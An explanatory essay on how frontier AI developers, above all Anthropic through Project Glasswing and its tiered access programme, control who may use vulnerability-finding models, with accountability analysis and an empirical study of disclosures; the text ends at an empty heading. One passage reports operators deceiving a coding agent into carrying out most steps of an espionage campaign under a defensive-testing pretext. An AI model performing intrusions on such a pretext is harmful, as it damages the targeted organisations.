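# Technology companies as security gatekeepers: private AI developers' power over global security and the charge of technological colonialism

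## The argument about private gatekeepers and the background it needs

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general AI models. During 2026 their strongest models became very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use to break in, steal data or cause damage. These models can search large bodies of code with little human guidance, doing work that used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Because the same skill helps attackers, the developers run restricted access programmes, under which they supply a model only to organisations or people they have selected or vetted. The main example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026.

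According to CNA's October 2026 report *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic reserves its least restricted access for a small group of organisations with authority to test power grids, flight systems and the infrastructure that moves money between banks. Anthropic vets each member together with the US government. A grid operator outside the group has to work under tighter restrictions or with weaker tools. Deciding who gets this access is an unfamiliar role for a private company. Anthropic can do it because it owns the model and can refuse to supply it, but a fuller explanation depends on how people find and repair flaws in software.

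### From flaw to patch

A typical vulnerability lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, so that a carefully made input overwrites whatever is stored next to it. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses such a flaw. Vendors employ people to look for vulnerabilities in their own products, and outsiders look too. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) counts about 7,200 external people and teams credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024. Many of them work for bug bounties, which vendors pay for each valid report.

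An outsider who finds a flaw normally tells the vendor, or the maintainers if the software is open source, and says nothing in public while they prepare a fix. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the silence has often lasted up to 90 days. The vendor then releases a patch, usually with a public notice, and the flaw gets a standard identifier in an international list. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch. With a zero-day, attackers are already using the vulnerability when it becomes publicly known, so this orderly sequence isn't possible. Mosk cites research in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone detected the attack.

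Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, popularized the 90-day rule. Under its *90+30 policy*, as of mid-2026, a vendor had 90 days from the report to release a patch, and Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch came out. If there was no patch by day 90, Project Zero published the details then, though a vendor that was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the deadline was 7 days instead of 90. The deadline gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry, and the extra 30 days give users time to install the fix.

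Publication informs attackers as well. Mosk cites earlier research which found that attacks on a vulnerability can rise by several orders of magnitude once it is public. Attackers can also learn from the patch, because anyone can compare the program before and after to see what the vendor changed. Language models can now turn a patch into a working exploit in 30 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*.

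The 90-day deadline also rested on the assumption that whoever found a flaw was probably the only one who knew of it. That assumption fails when many people run similar models over the same code, and both Google and Anthropic have dropped it. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Google's Project Zero will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

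In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that the maintainers who write the fixes will eventually burn out and give up. Anthropic's figures so far lend this some support. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight. Some of the reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling anyone, so the true share is probably higher.

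### Why one tool serves both sides

Confirming a software flaw and attacking through it are nearly the same task. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave to the first Glasswing members, needs only a short instruction and access to a program. As Mosk describes it, the model reads the code, identifies possible flaws, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. A vendor can use that exploit to check that the flaw is real and that the patch stops it, but a criminal could use it to break in.

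A developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, but the wording of a request often reveals little about who sent it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had deceived Anthropic's coding agent into treating the work as defensive security testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical steps and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. If a developer cannot tell attackers from defenders by their requests, it has to consider who the customer is. The developer then becomes a gatekeeper, an organisation that decides who may use a capability others need for their security.

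### The gatekeeper argument

The critics' case runs in five steps.

1. A few firms hold the capability. ExploitBench is a test in which models have to develop working exploits. Mosk gives Mythos Preview's score as 57.2, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's strongest model in that comparison, and 21.4 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Newer models have appeared since, but few organisations can afford to build them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

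2. Defence increasingly depends on that capability. A defender who searches with a weak model will tend to find flaws after an attacker who searches with a strong one. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. They also call the exposure prospective, because basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

3. The firm chooses who gets it. Mosk likens Glasswing to an export control, except that a company draws the line.

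4. Nobody outside the firm can review the choice. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, find that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They have in mind decisions to train and release models. A bank that a developer turns away is in a similar position unless a contract, a statute or a regulator gives it somewhere to appeal.

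5. So the firm holds unaccountable power over other people's security.

This argument does not assume that AI developers have bad motives. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, grants that many leaders of the frontier laboratories are thoughtful and serious, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system." Some critics go further and allege technological colonialism, in which foreign companies and their home states control technology that other countries depend on, set the terms of its use and take most of the gain.

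The argument depends largely on the word "unaccountable". Most companies choose their customers, and usually nobody objects, because a refused customer can go elsewhere. The argument also depends on two facts about frontier models: that a refused defender cannot get an equal substitute, and that the loss falls on people who had no part in the deal, such as the patients of a hospital whose supplier was refused access.

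### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens developed this definition while examining whether the institutions of the European Union answer to anyone.

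Explaining means more than publishing information, because the actor owes the explanation to a particular body and is not free to give whatever account it likes. Bovens therefore treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a substitute for it. A developer that publishes a blog post about its partners has been transparent. It would be explaining itself in Bovens's sense if it had to give a named body its criteria, the applications it refused and its reasons.

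Questioning lets the forum ask about what the explanation left out. The forum can challenge both the facts and whether the conduct was legitimate.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Bovens argues that it requires the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never punishes anyone. These can be formal, such as a fine or a veto, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. For instance, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly write that a record of decisions provides answerability, but that accountability begins only where the explanation can lead to correction or sanction.

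Bovens's definition of accountability allows informal and even self-imposed obligations, so a developer could claim some accountability already by pointing to a voluntary audit or to hard questions at a press conference. The definition also leaves open which forum matters, so a developer might answer fully to the US Department of Commerce without answering to anyone in Kenya.

### An earlier case: Starlink in Ukraine

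Private control over another country's security predates frontier AI. Ukraine's army has relied since 2022 on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In July 2025 Reuters published an investigation, which The Daily Asian Age reprinted as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk had a senior engineer cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that troops lost communications and failed to encircle a Russian position at Beryslav, a town Ukraine later retook. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier that the company "would never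 do such a thing." Reuters could not establish what prompted the order, exactly when Musk gave it or how long the outage lasted. The evidence for a similar order in Crimea is weaker. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered coverage there switched off. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it before an attack, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. Even in Musk's version, the head of a company turned down a government at war. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, also said publicly in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to keep Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive purposes. So even if the Kherson report is wrong, SpaceX has the power to limit a military's communications.

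### Four replies

Supporters of restricted access say that it gives selected defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers and other defenders lack. If those defenders make browsers, operating systems and network equipment, their patches protect everyone who uses the products, including people whose own governments and employers had no access to the model. On this view, whose software the members repair matters more than who the members are. This defense gains support if members find and fix many more flaws than before and if fewer of those flaws turn out to be zero-days. It loses support if members find flaws faster than they can write fixes, if attackers exploit the many newly published flaws, or if only the members' own products become more secure. Evidence that users installed the patches would be the most telling, but it is hard to get. Mosk's data cover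 what vendors disclosed and fixed, and cannot establish whether users installed the patches.

Another defence is that the alternatives are worse. The company could publish the model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough computing power can run. Attackers would then have it on the same day as defenders, users could train its safeguards away, and nobody could recall it. Or a government could take over the decision, but governments break into computers as well as protect them. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway on the growing tension between offensive and defensive interests in cyberspace. An agency that wants to spy through a flaw has a reason not to tell the vendor about it. Since September 2021, vendors in China have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within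 two days, which gives the state early knowledge of them. The strength of this defence depends partly on what happens to attacks after the release of a strong open-weight model, and on how governments behave once they control access, particularly whether they publish their rules. Even if both clearly supported the defence, a critic could accept that the company should keep the model and ask only that it answer to somebody for the list.

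Another reply is that a gatekeeper's power is temporary, because restricting a model achieves little once rivals offer an equal one freely. Mosk reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that two leading Chinese models performed on cyber tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the old 90-day disclosure period and several times the new 30-day one. The lag over successive generations of models matters most, since a developer that releases a stronger model every few months could stay ahead for years even though no single model does. It also matters whether the rivals who catch up restrict access too. This reply is in tension with the case for giving some defenders a head start, because if attackers can get an equal model as soon as other defenders can, the protection ends when the gatekeeper's power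 does.

The last reply is that the firms are less free than the argument implies. Customers can write guarantees into contracts or leave for a competitor, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that growing revenue from abroad makes it costly for American developers to cut off foreign users. States can do more. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forbade supplying its two most advanced models to foreign persons without permission. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. This reply can succeed only if there are cases in which a court, a regulator or a customer made a developer justify or change an access decision under rules that people knew beforehand. Cases in which only the developer's home government had any leverage, and used it for its own ends, would count against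 the reply. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Department of Commerce acted without published criteria. By Bovens's test, such an order can constrain a company without making it accountable to the businesses and government users that lost access.

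## Project Glasswing: how Anthropic chose who could use a restricted model

Two months before the Department of Commerce issued its order, Anthropic made its own decision about access and explained it only in general terms. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing with twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were the big cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; Apple; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations also received Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, described them as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure but did not name them.

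Anthropic had picked at least some of these organisations well before the announcement, since many partners had already used the model for several weeks. The public had learned of the model only in March, through a data leak, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). So outsiders could not comment on the choice while Anthropic was making it.

Members could use the model to search their own software and the open-source code they relied on, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulate break-ins on their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first fifty or so organisations. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

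The company also donated $4 million to open-source groups, whose maintainers would have to handle many of the reports. It gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security efforts, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because it could not yet stop people from misusing it. Developers protect public models partly with classifiers, automated filters that allow or block requests and answers. For Mythos Preview, such a filter would have to block a criminal's request for an exploit but allow a maintainer's. In its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no developer, itself included, had strong enough safeguards for models of this kind. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model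 first.

Anthropic also had to consider time. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and some of them might release theirs without safeguards, so members had to use their head start quickly. This urgency is probably the best explanation for which companies were on the first list, because a company in a hurry will turn to large firms that it already knows and that can assign a security team immediately.

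Weak safeguards are a good reason to keep a dangerous model from the general public, but they don't determine who should have it. Even if Anthropic could safely supply only fifty organisations, it still had to explain why it included JPMorganChase but not another large bank. The launch announcement contains no such explanation.

### The dispute over confidentiality

At first, partners had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and, according to Quartz, keep their findings inside the programme. The Next Web, in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, reported that findings went to Anthropic and not to other defenders. Under these terms, a member bank that found a flaw in a payment product could not warn other banks that used the product and were open to the same attack. Practice may have been looser than the contract, since Quartz also reported that large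 US banks were passing findings to community and regional banks outside the programme.

Anthropic said the participating organisations had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about being singled out by attackers once their membership became known. Both worries are reasonable, because an organisation with a long list of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target. They justify letting a partner keep quiet, but the agreement also stopped partners that wanted to speak.

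In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, objected in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He asked the company to nullify that part of the agreement so that members could share findings with trusted industry partners. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he wrote. He also urged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. His office reproduced the letter in a press release titled *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

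The revised terms, which Anthropic made public that month, went further than his request. Partners may now say they belong to Glasswing. They may also share findings, tools, working methods and code with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They must still follow the usual rules of coordinated disclosure and hold back details that would help an attacker.

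Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic had begun sending partners the new terms the week before Gottheimer wrote his letter. The letter may have hastened the public announcement, but it can't have started the revision. Gottheimer's office nevertheless presented the change as a response to the letter, and a later statement on Capitol Releases says that Anthropic announced it "following" the letter. The Next Web reported that financial regulators had also pressed in private for wider sharing, and Anthropic said the programme had "matured" to the point where broader sharing made sense.

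Outside pressure therefore probably had some effect, though no single critic can be credited with it. In Bovens's terms, a forum asked questions and Anthropic gave an explanation, with only its reputation at stake. The result was also limited, because members are now allowed to warn others but not required to. The dispute was about what members could say, so Anthropic kept its control over membership. As The Next Web noted, the 40 to 50 member organisations would still see the findings before anyone else.

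### From about 50 organisations to about 200

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. They brought in industries the first group had mostly lacked, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the expansion followed several weeks of close work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Existing members may therefore have had some influence over who joined, although Anthropic did not describe their role.

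The closest thing to a selection rule that Anthropic published for Glasswing is in its announcement. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Since the estimate holds only for "most" partners, some evidently fell below the figure, so it describes the group Anthropic had chosen and was not a requirement for entry. Anthropic did not explain how it counted the people affected. A strict 100 million threshold would have excluded the power company of any small country, however much harm a blackout there would cause.

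Each newcomer also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Such a condition makes sense because someone who broke into a careless member's systems could use the model through that member's account. Anthropic did not list the requirements in June.

Anthropic has never published the full list of members, its reasons for turning organisations down or any route of appeal. When the programme expanded, the company declined to name the additional participants, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders know of a few users beyond the launch partners, such as Mozilla and Cloudflare, because their results with the model are public.

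Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Vague criteria give an advantage to applicants who know someone at the company, which favours large firms over municipal water utilities.

Fear of attack is a fair reason to leave individual members off a public list. It doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't publish its criteria, the number of applicants it refused or its usual grounds for refusal, since it could have done so without identifying any organisation.

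### The public version and the three tiers

On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public, one week after writing that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed. It called this version Claude Fable 5 and gave a less restricted one, Claude Mythos 5, to partners that already had Mythos Preview. The release can be reconciled with the earlier statement, because Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and for Fable 5 it settled for strong ones. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the filters would also block some legitimate security work.

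The imprecision hardly matters to someone writing a spreadsheet macro or debugging a website, but it means that a security team can use the model without getting the skill most useful to them. So after June, Anthropic was mainly limiting who could use its models for security work, since anyone could pay to use them for other tasks.

The US government's order interrupted access to both models only days later. After access returned, Anthropic added another way to reach defenders. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, argued that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a user can try to steer the model towards something harmful. A product can use the model without giving customers direct access. Customers submit code they own, Mythos 5 scans it in the background, and they receive a list of flaws with suggested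 fixes but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its own scanning product for business customers in this way and invited other security companies to build it into theirs. It also offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, through which it had been relaxing the filters on its less powerful models for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced the combined programme's three tiers. The table below summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

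| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
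| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

The tiers differ a good deal in practice. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations in several stages. The model had five attempts at each of ten challenges, and Help Net Security reported the results in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Without membership, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The benchmark measures attacks, so many of the blocks in the lowest tier are intentional, and the results don't show how well a Defense member can search its own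 code for flaws.

Applicants now know much more about the requirements than they did in April. Organisations in the lowest tier must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace the keys to their accounts at least every seven days. Red Team members also need background checks and devices that the organisation controls. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can still qualify if it has been in business for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can show a recent report, contract or client reference.

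A new applicant to the top tier must prove that it has authority to test critical systems and describe what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough by itself, and Anthropic expects that most operators don't need this tier. Existing Glasswing members, which Anthropic had chosen largely for the importance of their code, moved into the tier without new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic's unexplained choices in the spring therefore still determine who has the widest access.

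An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The new application also goes to Anthropic, and there is no mention in the rules of an appeal to anyone else. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, a risk that a security firm has to accept if it builds its services on the model.

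### The pause of November 2026

Restricted access has lasted longer than the original plan might have suggested. Anthropic updated both lines of models over the autumn, but its newest Mythos model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to vetted organisations. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

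In the same essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, a decision that news reports tended to confuse with the release pause. The training delay gives Anthropic time to improve alignment and to protect the model from theft, while the release pause concerns misuse by customers and will last until the classifiers are good enough.

The release pause at least partly supports Anthropic's account of its motives, because the company gave the same reason in November as in April and held back products it could have sold. The pause also shows how much still depends on the company's own judgement, since Anthropic wrote the standard, found that its classifiers fell short and will decide when they meet it. If it keeps supplying new models to vetted organisations in the meantime, their advantage over everyone else will grow.

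### Objections to Anthropic's choices

Several launch partners had a commercial interest in the programme. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Glasswing members could use Mythos Preview through all three. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they stand to profit from having a better tool than their rivals for a few months. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay on how Glasswing could grow into an independent body for the whole industry, warns that such a body could become a cartel if it is badly designed.

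The author, who helped to design the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, fears that competitors would have to beg Anthropic and other incumbents for licences. The essay also quotes OpenAI, a direct competitor, which indirectly criticises Anthropic's hand-picked list by promising mechanisms that "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access".

Anthropic answers that the partners' systems make up a very large part of what attackers can reach. This is a good reason for including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on many of the world's devices, but a weaker one for including a bank, which mostly protects itself and its customers. It also doesn't explain why one security vendor got in before its competitors. Opening the programme to applications has since reduced the problem, but those competitors had already missed months of access.

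Independent researchers had a different complaint, that Anthropic had built Glasswing around organisations. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, but other security professionals had to wait for the verification programme. Individuals can now get Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, but not Red Team Access, which gives wider permission to develop exploits. Freelance researchers often need a working exploit to persuade a vendor that a flaw is serious.

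The best available defence of the bar on individuals is that an organisation can run background checks, control the devices its staff use and answer for them if something goes wrong. One person working alone can offer little of this. But a good record of reporting security flaws is also evidence of trustworthiness, and Anthropic already accepts it for the lowest tier. The company could accept a longer record, with closer monitoring, for the next tier.

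Critics also suspected a sales campaign. Anthropic announced in April that its model was too dangerous to release, and around the beginning of June it filed confidentially to go public. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation close to $1 trillion, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*. The Glasswing expansion and the release of Fable 5 followed within days. An industry source told the Washington Examiner, in *Security expert*, that Anthropic's hype had set a precedent for the sector. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

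The claim that the danger was invented is weak, because the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistage attacks, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic judges how dangerous its model is, decides who may have it and profits when people believe it is powerful. Even the $100 million in credits was a discount on Anthropic's own product and introduced it to some very large customers.

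Amodei replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. He also says he hopes that responsible conduct will attract staff and customers, so that competitors feel pressure to copy it. If he is right, restraint can be profitable, and Anthropic's gains don't prove bad faith, though they make the sacrifice hard for outsiders to measure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the November essay, but a single day's trading is poor evidence of what a delay will cost.

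The last objection is that nobody gave Anthropic a mandate. A company that chooses which power grids and banks to protect first is making a decision about national security, and sometimes about the security of other countries. Anthropic wrote at the launch that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and did not claim to be neutral between states.

Anthropic's leaders largely accept that a company should not hold this power alone. In June Amodei called for a system in which the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But both statements are about whether a developer may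 release a model, and a government could decide that without giving a utility that was refused access anywhere to complain.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over work of this kind. Since then, it has instead reviewed applicants for the top tier together with the US government. For an American applicant, this brings in officials who answer to Congress and the courts, but a grid operator in another country now needs approval from both a foreign company and a foreign government.

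## What restricted access did to software security

Anthropic defended its choice of partners by pointing to everyone who uses the partners' software. By November 2026, enough public data existed for a first test of that defence. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compared 13 selected firms with others that could not get the model. His study covers what big vendors disclosed about their own products, while Anthropic's figures cover the open-source code it searched itself.

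### How the study works

The 13 firms are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. CVEs are the standard identifiers for disclosed flaws, and each record gives the date, the vendor and often the finder. Mosk used all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in a Chinese national database. He identified the flaws attackers had used from two catalogues, one kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the other by VulnCheck, a private security company.

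His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. None of them could join Glasswing at any point, because Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models. He also added Russian firms, which are barred too, but they disclosed only ten flaws in the study period and the result did not change. As a further check, he used 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle and Intel. That comparison stops in May 2026 because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in the June expansion.

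Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Mosk measured how each firm's monthly disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it, and compared the selected firms' change with the Chinese firms' change. If flaws became easier to find everywhere in the spring of 2026, both groups should have risen, and the comparison removes the shared part. In simplified form the equation is:

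log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws a firm disclosed in a month, and "access" is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always disclosing far more than Xiaomi. The month effect accounts for whatever happened to all firms at once. β is the estimated effect of access after both adjustments.

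The estimate holds only if both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Glasswing. Mosk tested this by treating the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, and found no effect. He also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules around the time of the launch, which would have exaggerated the gap. But Anthropic did not pick its partners at random. They are much larger than most of the Chinese firms and might have pulled ahead in 2026 for other reasons.

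### More flaws found, and more serious ones

Mosk's β of 0.784 corresponds to a rise of about 120 per cent in disclosed flaws. The selected firms had each been disclosing an average of 29 a month, and access added about 36. High-impact flaws, those that can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 per cent, or 23 a month per firm. The model also found more than simple memory errors, which a crash can confirm automatically. Flaws that require an understanding of what a program is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much.

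The firms were probably not clearing out old reports. The median gap between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. The firms' own security teams, who had the model, were credited with 32 flaws a month per firm, up from about 4.

The firms behind these averages differed widely. Google's monthly disclosures rose from 70 flaws before the launch to 671 after June, and Microsoft's rose from about 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed. JPMorganChase disclosed no flaws at any time. A bank writes software mostly for its own use, so any benefit it got from the model would not appear in these records.

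The selected firms' disclosures rose by only about 40 per cent relative to those of the 26 large non-Chinese firms, and that estimate is less certain. Part of the difference is timing, since this comparison covers only the first two months of access, when the lead over Chinese firms was also smaller. But the 26 firms, unlike the Chinese firms, could also use the strong American models on public sale. When Mosk separated out the effect of Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February, the increase he could attribute to Mythos Preview fell from 120 per cent to roughly 60 per cent. The 120 per cent figure therefore probably overstates what the restricted model added for firms that could already buy the public ones.

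More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write the fixes. Mosk checked this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, reports them to vendors and notes when the fix comes out. The selected firms took no longer to release fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also passed on fixes as quickly as before.

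Both measures leave out flaws still waiting for a fix, and there may be many. Anthropic wrote in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Fixing flaws may well have become the bottleneck at these companies too, out of public view.

### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but no fewer attacks

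Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the selected firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, and the share of flaws that were zero-days fell by about 70 per cent. Both shares could have fallen without any change in the number of attacks if more flaws were published.

Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 per cent. The firms then get a better search tool and disclose 2,500 flaws, and attackers again exploit 14. The exploited share has fallen by 60 per cent, to 0.56 per cent, even though the number of exploited flaws is the same.

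Mosk's counts roughly fit this pattern. Both before and after the launch, the selected firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of disclosed flaws that were exploited fell, which he calls "dilution". The counts rule out a doubling of exploited flaws, but they are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall. Even the decline in the share depends on which comparison is used, and Mosk describes it as "suggestive rather than established".

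| Change at the selected firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down about two thirds | No significant change |
| Share exploited within three months | No significant change | Down about two thirds |
| Share that were zero-days | Down about 70% | Down about 60% |
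| Number exploited | Too few cases to estimate | No significant change |

The zero-day result adds less than it appears to. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody has detected an attack. A flaw found by scanning code is, almost by definition, one that nobody has caught attackers using, so adding thousands of such flaws to the total lowers the zero-day share nearly automatically.

The result does show that attackers were generally not using the additional flaws when the firms disclosed them. Glasswing's head start can only work if firms find flaws before attackers do. But the number of zero-days had not fallen, as it should have if Glasswing were already preventing attacks. Mosk gives two reasons why a real effect might not be visible yet. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The selected firms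 also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

A standard system for predicting how likely attackers are to use a flaw scored the extra flaws about the same as earlier ones. In the comparison with the large non-Chinese firms, public exploit code, which is mostly written by researchers to demonstrate a flaw, also kept pace with disclosures. Attackers had more material to work with but, so far, have not used more of it. One explanation is that they have limited time and pick the most profitable flaws. If so, cheaper attack tools could lead them to use more.

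### Where the outside researchers went

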